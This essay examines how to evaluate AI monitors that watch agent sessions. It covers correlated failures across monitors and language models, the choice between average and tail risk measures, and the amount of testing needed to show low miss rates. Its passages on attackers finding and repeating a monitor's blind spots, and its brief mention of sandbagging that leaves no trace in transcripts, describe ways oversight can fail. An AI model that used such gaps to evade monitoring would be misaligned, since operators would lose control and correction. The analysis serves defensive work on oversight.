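Surprisingly, programs' failures can be dependent even if the programmers never talk to each other or make the same error for the same reason. Failures are dependent on average whenever some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee compared this with tossing two coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under the other. Overall, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the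 tosses were independent.

Small variations in the probability of failure across inputs can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In a hypothetical example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that about 99% of inputs would cause no version to fail and that at most 10% of versions would fail on any one input. The average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions reduced failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would have been more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

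The rule applies to pairs chosen at random from one population, and an operator can do better by choosing monitors that fail on different cases. For two different types of monitor, the chance that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their per-case miss probabilities. One monitor of type A and one of type B would together miss 0.02%, half as much as two of type A. Two monitors of type B with different blind spots would together miss nothing. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely.

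Stacking also produces more false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions, the pair flags between 1% and 2%, or 10,000 to 20,000 a day for the company. To stay under a fixed limit on false alarms, the operator may have to raise both thresholds and lose some of the extra detections.

### An experiment with 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers had hoped that the versions would fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

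Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on another million.

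The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

In the published counts, a single program failed on an average of about 700 tests in a million, and a pair failed together on an average of about 13. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54. This is a large gain, but much smaller than the factor of about 1,900 that would have been expected if the programs had failed independently.

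Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle they form either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time programming shared several faults with others.

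The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli later argued more generally that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

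### Shared errors among language models

Many AI monitors are language models, and different companies train theirs in similar ways on similar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at two large sets of multiple-choice results and asked how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
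|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

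These figures don't translate directly into miss rates for a stack of monitors. A monitor has only two possible answers, so two monitors that are both wrong about a harmful session always agree. The stack's miss rate depends on how often both are wrong, which Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess:

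κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For yes-or-no decisions, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. On harmful cases, κ is 0 for two monitors of type A and 1 for two of type B. Goel and colleagues used a version of κ that also accounts for how confident the models are. Across 130 models, they found that κ rose with ability, even between models from different developers.

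Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of that reflects real differences in accuracy, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues also found that judges favoured models from their own provider. Even a single monitor may therefore be more likely to accept an agent's mistakes if both come from the same family.

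Both studies used models that are well over a year old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. That doesn't help someone answering a legal question unless they know which model to believe, but a monitoring system can raise an alarm whenever any of its models does, if the operator can tolerate the false alarms. All 15 models were wrong on the other 1.6% of the questions. If each had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on about 0.003%.

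These all test knowledge or reasoning, and two monitors looking for sabotage in an agent's work might share more or fewer of their errors. The company could check by running both monitors on the same planted sessions and comparing the share that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates.

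## The arguments for judging by the average and by the tail

An operator wants its monitor to let through as little harm as possible. The amount it lets through depends on how common each kind of harm is, how often the monitor misses it and how much damage a miss does. The case for judging a monitor by its average performance comes from adding up this damage across all kinds of harm.

### Expected loss

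Let p(x) be the share of harmful cases that are of kind x, c(x) the cost of missing one, and m(x) the chance that the monitor misses it. Each kind adds p(x) × c(x) × m(x) to the expected loss per harmful case, so

L = Σ p(x) c(x) m(x).

If every miss costs the same amount c, then c comes out of the sum:

L = c Σ p(x) m(x) = cM,

where M is the average miss rate. So when costs are equal, the monitor with the lower average miss rate has the lower expected loss, wherever its misses fall. Monitor B in the previous section, which missed one kind of harm every time, would cost its operator half as much as monitor A.

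Many small losses also add up to a predictable total. The company in the running example has 3,650 harmful sessions a year and misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, it will miss between about 157 and 208 sessions in 95% of years. At $1,000 each, it could budget about $180,000 a year and treat misses as a running cost.

### When the average is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The essay is about training AI systems in general, but the same condition applies to monitors.

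Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

This limit per decision is proportional to ρk/√T, so it falls by a factor of 10 when the number of decisions, T, rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. But the limit is meaningful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

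Under this condition, a change in the mix of cases is not a serious problem. The system does badly until someone retrains it on the new cases, but it does little harm in the meantime. Mathematicians can prove a limit of this form for a simple class of training problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but acknowledges that nobody can prove it.

In an earlier example, attackers adopted a new method that caused about 45 extra misses a day. If the company took two weeks to notice and retrain its monitor, it would have about 630 extra misses. At $100 each, these would cost $63,000, which the company could probably absorb. But if any one miss could destroy the only copy of its customers' records, the company could lose them before it retrained the monitor.

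A monitor also raises no alarm when it misses a session, so the company can't learn from the miss unless it finds out some other way. The formal version assumes this problem doesn't arise. Undetected misses could let even small harms build up for years. Christiano has a similar worry that low-stakes situations can get much worse in thousands of small steps if people don't understand what the AI is doing.

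The case for tail measures depends on four premises about the harm caused by misses, the mix of cases, the difficulty of detection and the scale of use.

### Some misses are irreversible and far costlier

A leaked password can be changed, but nothing can make a leaked medical record private again. A single loss can also be too large for a company to survive. Suppose a company has $10 million in reserves. A thousand misses a year at $1,000 each would cost it $1 million a year, the same average cost as a 5% yearly chance of a single $20 million loss. The company can survive the small losses indefinitely, but the risk of the large one gives it a 40% chance of going bankrupt within ten years.

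The objection is that people accept small risks of irreversible loss all the time. Anyone who crosses a street risks death to save a few minutes, and it would be absurd never to cross one. An operator can also add the value of the lost business to the cost of the $20 million miss, so that the average reflects it.

That is right, but it means abandoning the average miss rate, which counts a leaked medical record and a changed password equally. The premise therefore rules out an average that ignores how much harm each miss does, but not one that accounts for it.

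### The mix of cases in use will differ from the test

A monitor's average performance depends on the mix of harmful cases, and the mix in the test may differ from the mix in real use. One objection is that the error can go either way, since real cases may be easier than the test cases. The operator can also keep measuring the real mix and reweight the test results to match it.

Whether this is good enough depends on why the mix changes. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that people often confuse two situations. If someone is searching for a system's failures, the risk depends on whether failures exist and how hard they are to find, but if failures come from a process that isn't aimed at finding them, it depends on how common they are. Ten smart people checking a misaligned AI's plans would probably overlook something, because the AI would choose plans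 with problems they would miss. But ordinary training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so if half the models it could produce were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one.

Monitors A and B show how much this matters. A misses 2% of every kind of harm, and B misses one kind in 100 every time. Suppose an attacker tries the kinds in random order, can see which attempts succeed, and repeats the first kind that does:

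| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any success in 20 attempts | 33% | 20% |
| Average successes in 20 attempts | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Average successes in 200 attempts | 4 | 150 |

B is more likely to block all of the first 20 attempts, but once the attacker finds B's blind spot, every later attempt succeeds.

The figures for A assume that each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. If A always misses the same sessions, an attacker who can repeat a successful session exactly will do about as well against A as against B. B lets through half as many attacks as A when each attacker gets only one attempt and attackers can't share what they learn. So the premise is strongest when attackers can practise, for example on their own copy of the monitor.

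### The costliest cases may be the hardest to detect

If misses are no more common among costly cases than among cheap ones, the expected loss is just the average cost times the average miss rate. In general there is another term:

E[c(X)m(X)] = E[c(X)] × E[m(X)] + Cov(c(X), m(X)).

The covariance is positive if the monitor tends to miss the costlier cases, and the simple product is then too low.

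The covariance could also be negative. Stealing a whole database usually takes more steps than leaking one record, so the monitor has more chances to detect it. Developers also work hardest on the kinds of harm they fear most.

Whether more harmful cases are harder to detect probably depends on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. An accident doesn't become harder to see because it is serious, but someone planning serious harm has a strong reason to hide it. METR's warning that real sandbagging might leave no trace in a transcript is about such deliberate concealment. The most harmful cases may also be hard to detect because they are rare. Players of the baggage-screening game described earlier did much worse on the rarest items, but that is evidence about how rarity affects people, not about severity or AI monitors. An operator should test whether its own monitor does worse on more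 harmful cases rather than assume it does.

### Large-scale use will reach the tail

Suppose one in 1,000 harmful sessions is of an especially dangerous kind. A test on 500 randomly chosen harmful sessions has a 61% chance of including none of that kind, but the company has a 97% chance of meeting at least one in a year of use. If the kind were 100 times rarer, the company's yearly chance would fall to about 3.6%. Among 1,000 such companies using the same monitor, though, about 36 would still meet one each year.

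A defender of averages can answer that running more sessions doesn't change which monitor is better. Ten times as many sessions means ten times the expected loss with each monitor, and perhaps ten times the benefit from the agents.

This is correct for choosing between monitors, but scale does change which risks an operator can reasonably ignore. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that one person may sensibly ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but a regulator should take it seriously if 200 million people face it, because it would harm 400 of them on average. And if one miss is enough to ruin the operator, averaging over many other sessions doesn't help.

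### Weighting misses by their cost

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful cases. Missing any of the first 999 causes 1 unit of harm, and missing the last one causes 10,000. One monitor has a 5% chance of missing each case, and another misses only the last one.

| | Misses 5% of everything | Misses only the costly case |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average loss per harmful case | 0.55 | 10 |
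| Share of the total possible cost that gets through | 5% | 91% |

The second monitor's miss rate is a fiftieth of the first's, but its loss is about 18 times as large. Its average harm times its average miss rate is only 0.011, so nearly all of its loss comes from the covariance between harm and miss rate.

This also supports the best reply to tail measures, though it looks like an argument for them. The average loss in the table is an ordinary average, and it ranks the two monitors correctly once it includes the costs. A defender of averages can make the same reply to every premise so far. Evaluators can correct p(x) if the mix has changed, and measure m(x) for costly cases if those are hard to detect. On this view, the tail argument shows that the inputs to the average are bad, and the remedy is to improve them.

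The inputs don't even need to be very accurate. If C is the cost of the costly case, the two monitors have the same expected loss when

0.05 × (999 + C) = C,

which gives C ≈ 53. An operator who is sure that the costly case is at least 100 times as bad as an ordinary one can choose the first monitor without deciding whether the true figure is 1,000 or 1,000,000. If the operator is sure of the cost of 10,000 but not of the frequency, the first monitor is better unless the costly case makes up less than about one in 190,000 harmful cases.

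Deciding whether to accept the first monitor at all is harder. If the worst failure causes a loss of 10,000, the monitor's average loss is 0.55, but if it causes a loss of 1,000,000, the average is 50. Someone who plans to relax another safeguard because of this monitor needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

### Unknown costs and heavy tails

Sometimes no amount of ordinary evidence can determine the average loss. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (2009), shows how this can happen even when the losses seem well behaved.

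Suppose that changes in people's living standards follow a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare, and that economists must estimate its width from past observations. However many observations they have, there is some chance that the curve is much wider than they estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a heavier tail, in which the probability of a disaster falls much more slowly as the disaster gets bigger.

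Weitzman also assumed that people value an extra unit of consumption more the poorer they are. In the model, as disasters get worse, this value rises faster than their probability falls, so its expectation is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. More data make the curve's width more certain, but the expectation stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption based on what a society would pay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. If the figure used is about 100 times consumption per person, similar to those economists use for an individual's life, the minimum is 1% of current consumption. If it is ten times higher, the minimum is 0.1%. Nobody knows the right figure for a whole civilisation, and the expected loss can depend heavily on it.

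A simpler calculation shows when this would matter for a monitor. Suppose the chance that a missed case costs more than c is 1/cᵃ, for any c above 1, and that no miss can cost more than some maximum. The average cost of a miss is then:

| Value of a | Maximum of 1 million | Maximum of 100 million | Maximum of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,999 | 19,999 | 199,999 |

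When a is 2, the maximum makes no practical difference to the average. When a is 1.1, extreme costs account for much of the average, but it would never exceed 11 even with no maximum. When a is 0.5, the average depends almost entirely on the maximum, so however precisely an operator calculated a cost-weighted average, it would mostly reflect a guess about the worst thing that could happen.

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, called the second pattern weak tail dominance and the third strong tail dominance. He doubted that anyone had found a real example of the third. A heavy tail isn't enough to produce Weitzman's result, which also requires an extreme dislike of risk. Under Weitzman's assumptions, before the minimum is added, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit.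 Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, similarly argued that there must be a limit to how much people value an extra unit of consumption, and that any such limit makes the expectation finite.

Weitzman had anticipated this reply. A limit makes the average finite, but the average may still be huge and depend on a limit that nobody knows how to set. In the last row of the table, every average is finite, but none is much use to someone who doesn't know the maximum.

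Nordhaus also argued that if no available policy can prevent the worst outcome, its severity doesn't affect which policy is best. Likewise, if two monitors are equally likely to miss the most catastrophic kind of harm, an operator can compare them without knowing how severe that harm would be. Its severity still matters when the operator decides whether to run the agent at all.

Weitzman accepted that the problem goes away when there is good reason to believe total damage is limited. Operators can often create such a limit themselves. An agent that can only edit files on a test server, with no access to payments or customer data, can't cause a $10 billion loss. Judging by the average is much easier to defend for that agent than for one with access to everything.

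### Maximin

If the probabilities are unknown, one approach is to ignore them and follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used this rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked the maximin rule with an example. You live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than a dull job, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let such an unlikely event decide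 the choice.

The rule gives even less guidance for monitors. Nearly every monitor will miss some possible catastrophe, so nearly all have the same worst outcome. The only ways to avoid that outcome are to flag every session or switch the agents off.

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins an election and receiving $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you act as if the candidate has at least a one-half chance of winning. Similarly, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

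Sunstein's later article *‘We simply do not know’* replies that people's choices can reveal probabilities that have no sound basis. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. When nobody has grounds for a probability, maximin isn't necessarily irrational.

Rawls set three conditions for using the rule: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser has little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. A company might meet all three when deciding whether to save a few minutes a week by letting an agent change a chemical plant's controls without human review. It would not meet them when deciding whether to let agents edit draft documents, because a terrible outcome is unlikely and the time saved could be large.

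Sunstein worries most about people following the rule when those conditions don't hold. A society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on preventing the first one and have nothing left for a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening. An operator can make the same mistake with its false-alarm budget by lowering the threshold for one feared kind of harm until reviewers have no time for anything else. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but allows exceptions for heavy tails and unknown probabilities.

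People also reason about worst cases for purposes other than deciding whether to accept a monitor. Shlegeris gives the example of cryptographers, who assume that someone is reading every message because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Researchers may also study unusually bad scenarios because they think their work will make the most difference there. These are good reasons to look for a monitor's worst failures, but they don't show that the failures are likely enough to justify rejecting it.

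Another of Shlegeris's reasons does bear on whether to accept a monitor. There may be 100 different ways for something to go wrong, each far-fetched. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would happen, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them one at a time.

### How fear distorts judgements about small risks

A vivid worst case can make people pay too little attention to its probability, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. *Probability Neglect* describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee that asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

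| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the chance from 1% to 99% made people willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average offer rose by 173% if the question described the cancer plainly and by 81% if it described the cancer in gruesome detail. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. A later paper, *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), reports that a tenfold change in a vividly described cancer risk made no difference to what people would pay.

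An operator that has just had a frightening incident may therefore demand too much of its next monitor on that kind of harm. But people can also treat a small risk as if it were zero. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt after hearing that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. These findings are a reason to write down the costs, the probabilities and the acceptance threshold before an incident happens, but they don't favour either the average or the tail.

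### Expected shortfall as a limited worst case

The operator can take a middle position between trusting the test mix completely and assuming the worst. They can ask how badly the monitor would do if the mix changed against it by a limited amount.

Let w(x) be the factor by which case x becomes more or less common than in the test, and suppose that no factor can exceed 1/α. The factors must average 1, because the shares still have to add up to 100%. The highest miss rate that any permitted change can produce is

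max E[w(X)m(X)], with 0 ≤ w(x) ≤ 1/α and E[w(X)] = 1.

The worst mix assigns the largest factor, 1/α, to one case at a time, starting with the case the monitor is most likely to miss and working down. Cases that made up a fraction α of the test then make up α × 1/α, or 100%, of the new mix, so all other cases get a factor of zero. The miss rate on this mix is the average miss probability over the worst fraction α of cases, which is the expected shortfall.

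At α = 10%, any case can become up to ten times as common as in the test. At α = 100%, no case can become more common, so the result is the ordinary average. As α approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst case, as in Harsanyi's description of maximin.

The same method works for expected losses if c(x)m(x) replaces m(x). For the two monitors in the example with one costly case, it gives:

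| Largest permitted increase | Miss rate: misses 5% of everything | Miss rate: misses only the costly case | Loss: misses 5% of everything | Loss: misses only the costly case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 100%) | 5% | 0.1% | 0.55 | 10 |
| 10 times (α = 10%) | 5% | 1% | 5 | 100 |
| 100 times (α = 1%) | 5% | 10% | 50 | 1,000 |

The monitor with the blind spot has the higher expected loss even without reweighting, but it looks better by miss rate until the high-loss case can become more than 50 times as common. A tail measure that ignores the size of losses can therefore do worse than an average that includes it. If the tail measure does include the size of losses, its reweighting also protects against errors in estimating them. Expected loss depends only on the product of a case's frequency and the loss it causes, so a case that turns out to be ten times as harmful contributes as much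 as if it were ten times as common.

This approach largely avoids Harsanyi's objection, because an unlikely case can have only limited influence. At α = 10%, a case that makes up one in a million test inputs can make up at most one in 100,000 inputs in the new mix. That limit is reasonable if the mix drifts by itself, but it gives little protection against an attacker who finds the case and sends nothing else. If attackers can do that, the miss rate on the worst group is the better measure.

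An operator can also combine the average and the tail by setting a limit on expected shortfall and choosing the monitor with the lowest average loss among those that meet it. People seem to like rules of this kind. According to *‘We simply do not know’*, when Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked people how to distribute goods in a society, most wanted the highest average, provided nobody fell below a minimum.

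The operator still has to choose α, and can do so by estimating how much more common a kind of harm might become. If past attacks have made one kind ten times as common within a week, 10% is a sensible starting point. No choice of α helps with a kind of harm that the test left out, because its share of the test is zero and multiplying that share leaves it at zero.

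## How much testing a very low miss rate needs

The measures in the last two sections assume that miss rates are known. In practice an operator has to estimate them from a test, and a small test gives little information about a low rate. Even if Claude Code's classifier had caught all 52 real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, its true miss rate could still have been above 5%.

### The rule of three

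Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is m, and a tester runs it on n independent harmful cases. It catches them all with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any value of m that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

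m ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: if a monitor misses none of n cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. If it misses k cases, the bound is the value of m at which the chance of k or fewer misses falls to 5%. The exact binomial formula gives these sample sizes:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
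| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A test that allows one miss needs about 58% more cases, but a good monitor is more likely to pass it. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass the 299-case test for a 1% bound 74% of the time, and the 473-case test 92% of the time. The tester has to choose between the two tests before seeing any results.

These bounds apply to the average over whatever mix of cases the tester used. Judging a monitor by the kind of harm it misses most often takes far more data. A separate 1% bound for each of 100 kinds of harm takes 29,900 cases, or 299 of each kind. For 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold, the tester needs 757 cases of each kind with no misses, or 75,700 in total.

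The company in the running example would need a miss rate of about one in 35,000 to have a 90% chance of a year without a miss. Showing that rate takes about 105,000 harmful sessions without a miss. The company has 3,650 harmful sessions a year, so collecting that many from its own traffic would take 29 years, even if somebody could find every one.

False alarms are much easier to test. Showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and the company gets that many in about seven hours. It should still spread the sample over several weeks, because sessions from one morning may resemble each other. Somebody also has to check whether each alarm is false. One session in 100,000 is harmful, so if the company counted every alarm as false, even a perfect monitor would seem to have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

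### Duplicates, repeated tests and wrong labels

The rule of three assumes independent cases. A developer can turn 100 harmful sessions into 3,000 by changing names and wording, but if the monitor treats all 30 versions of a session alike, the test still has only 100 independent cases. A clean result then gives a bound of 3% instead of 0.1%. If the versions are only partly alike, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

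n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of versions of each session and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on two versions of the same session. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases are worth about 194, and the bound is about 1.5%.

Repeated testing also weakens the bound. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If its developer retests it on new cases each time, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The same is true if the developer tests 14 equally bad monitors and deploys whichever one passes. To allow for ten attempts, the developer can divide the 5% chance among them, which raises the requirement to 528 cases without a miss per attempt.

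Reusing the same cases is worse, because a developer can train the monitor on the ones it missed without improving it on anything else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault. They conclude that the only way to trust the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

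Wrong labels put a floor under the measured miss rate. Suppose a share e of the test cases labelled harmful are actually harmless. A good monitor leaves most of these alone, and the tester counts each one as a miss:

measured miss rate = (1 − e)m + e(1 − f),

where f is the false-alarm rate. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a monitor that never misses and has a false-alarm rate of 1% will have a measured miss rate of 0.99%. It would fail the 2,995-case test with about 30 apparent misses. METR estimated that about 6% of the labels on MALT's unreviewed transcripts were wrong, which is far too many for showing a miss rate of 1%.

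The tester can recheck the 30 apparent misses by hand, but this won't reveal the opposite mistake, where a labeller overlooks a harmful session and it never enters the test. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful sessions and the labellers find 950 of them. If the monitor catches those 950 and misses the other 50, its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate is 5%. This could easily happen if the labellers and the monitor overlook the same subtle cases, especially if the labeller is a model similar to the monitor.

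Sometimes the correct label depends on what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may or may not have been necessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done, and may get it wrong. An AI monitor that blocks commands before they run creates the same problem.

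### The limits of testing software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. They calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure:

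| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing faults had reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

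Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose two programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Likewise, showing that a stack of monitors has a miss rate below 0.01% without assuming independence still takes about 30,000 harmful cases, all of them caught.

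Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would take over a million years to test, but a program that receives one input a day and can process it in a tenth of a second would take 1.3 years.

Many AI monitors fit this exception, because they can read stored sessions much faster than the sessions arise. One copy of the company's monitor, taking ten seconds per session, could read 105,000 harmful sessions in 12 days. Getting that many independent sessions with correct labels is harder. Butler and Finelli also noted that checking a program's answer often takes longer than running the program.

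Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats an unknown failure rate as something an observer can assign probabilities to. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, the chance of surviving a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a monitor that has caught 3,000 harmful cases in a row has about an even chance of catching the next 3,000.

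Repairing faults brings diminishing returns. After 40 failures in tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove ones that matter less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

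Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could know software was this reliable before it had been used a great deal, not that such reliability was impossible. One solution is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

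### Automated cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate takes 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

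That is the easiest version of the task. They also calculated the distance needed to show that automated cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test would detect the difference:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
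| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to show before sale that the cars caused few enough deaths or injuries. They called for other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

Since then, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven about as far as their first calculation required. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026),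 found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries. Kalra and Paddock doubted that test driving alone could show this, partly because small improvements take so many miles to detect. But Waymo's reported improvement is much larger than the 20% in their example. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had only about three in 271 million miles, so chance could easily hide or create a difference. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not apply to other roads.

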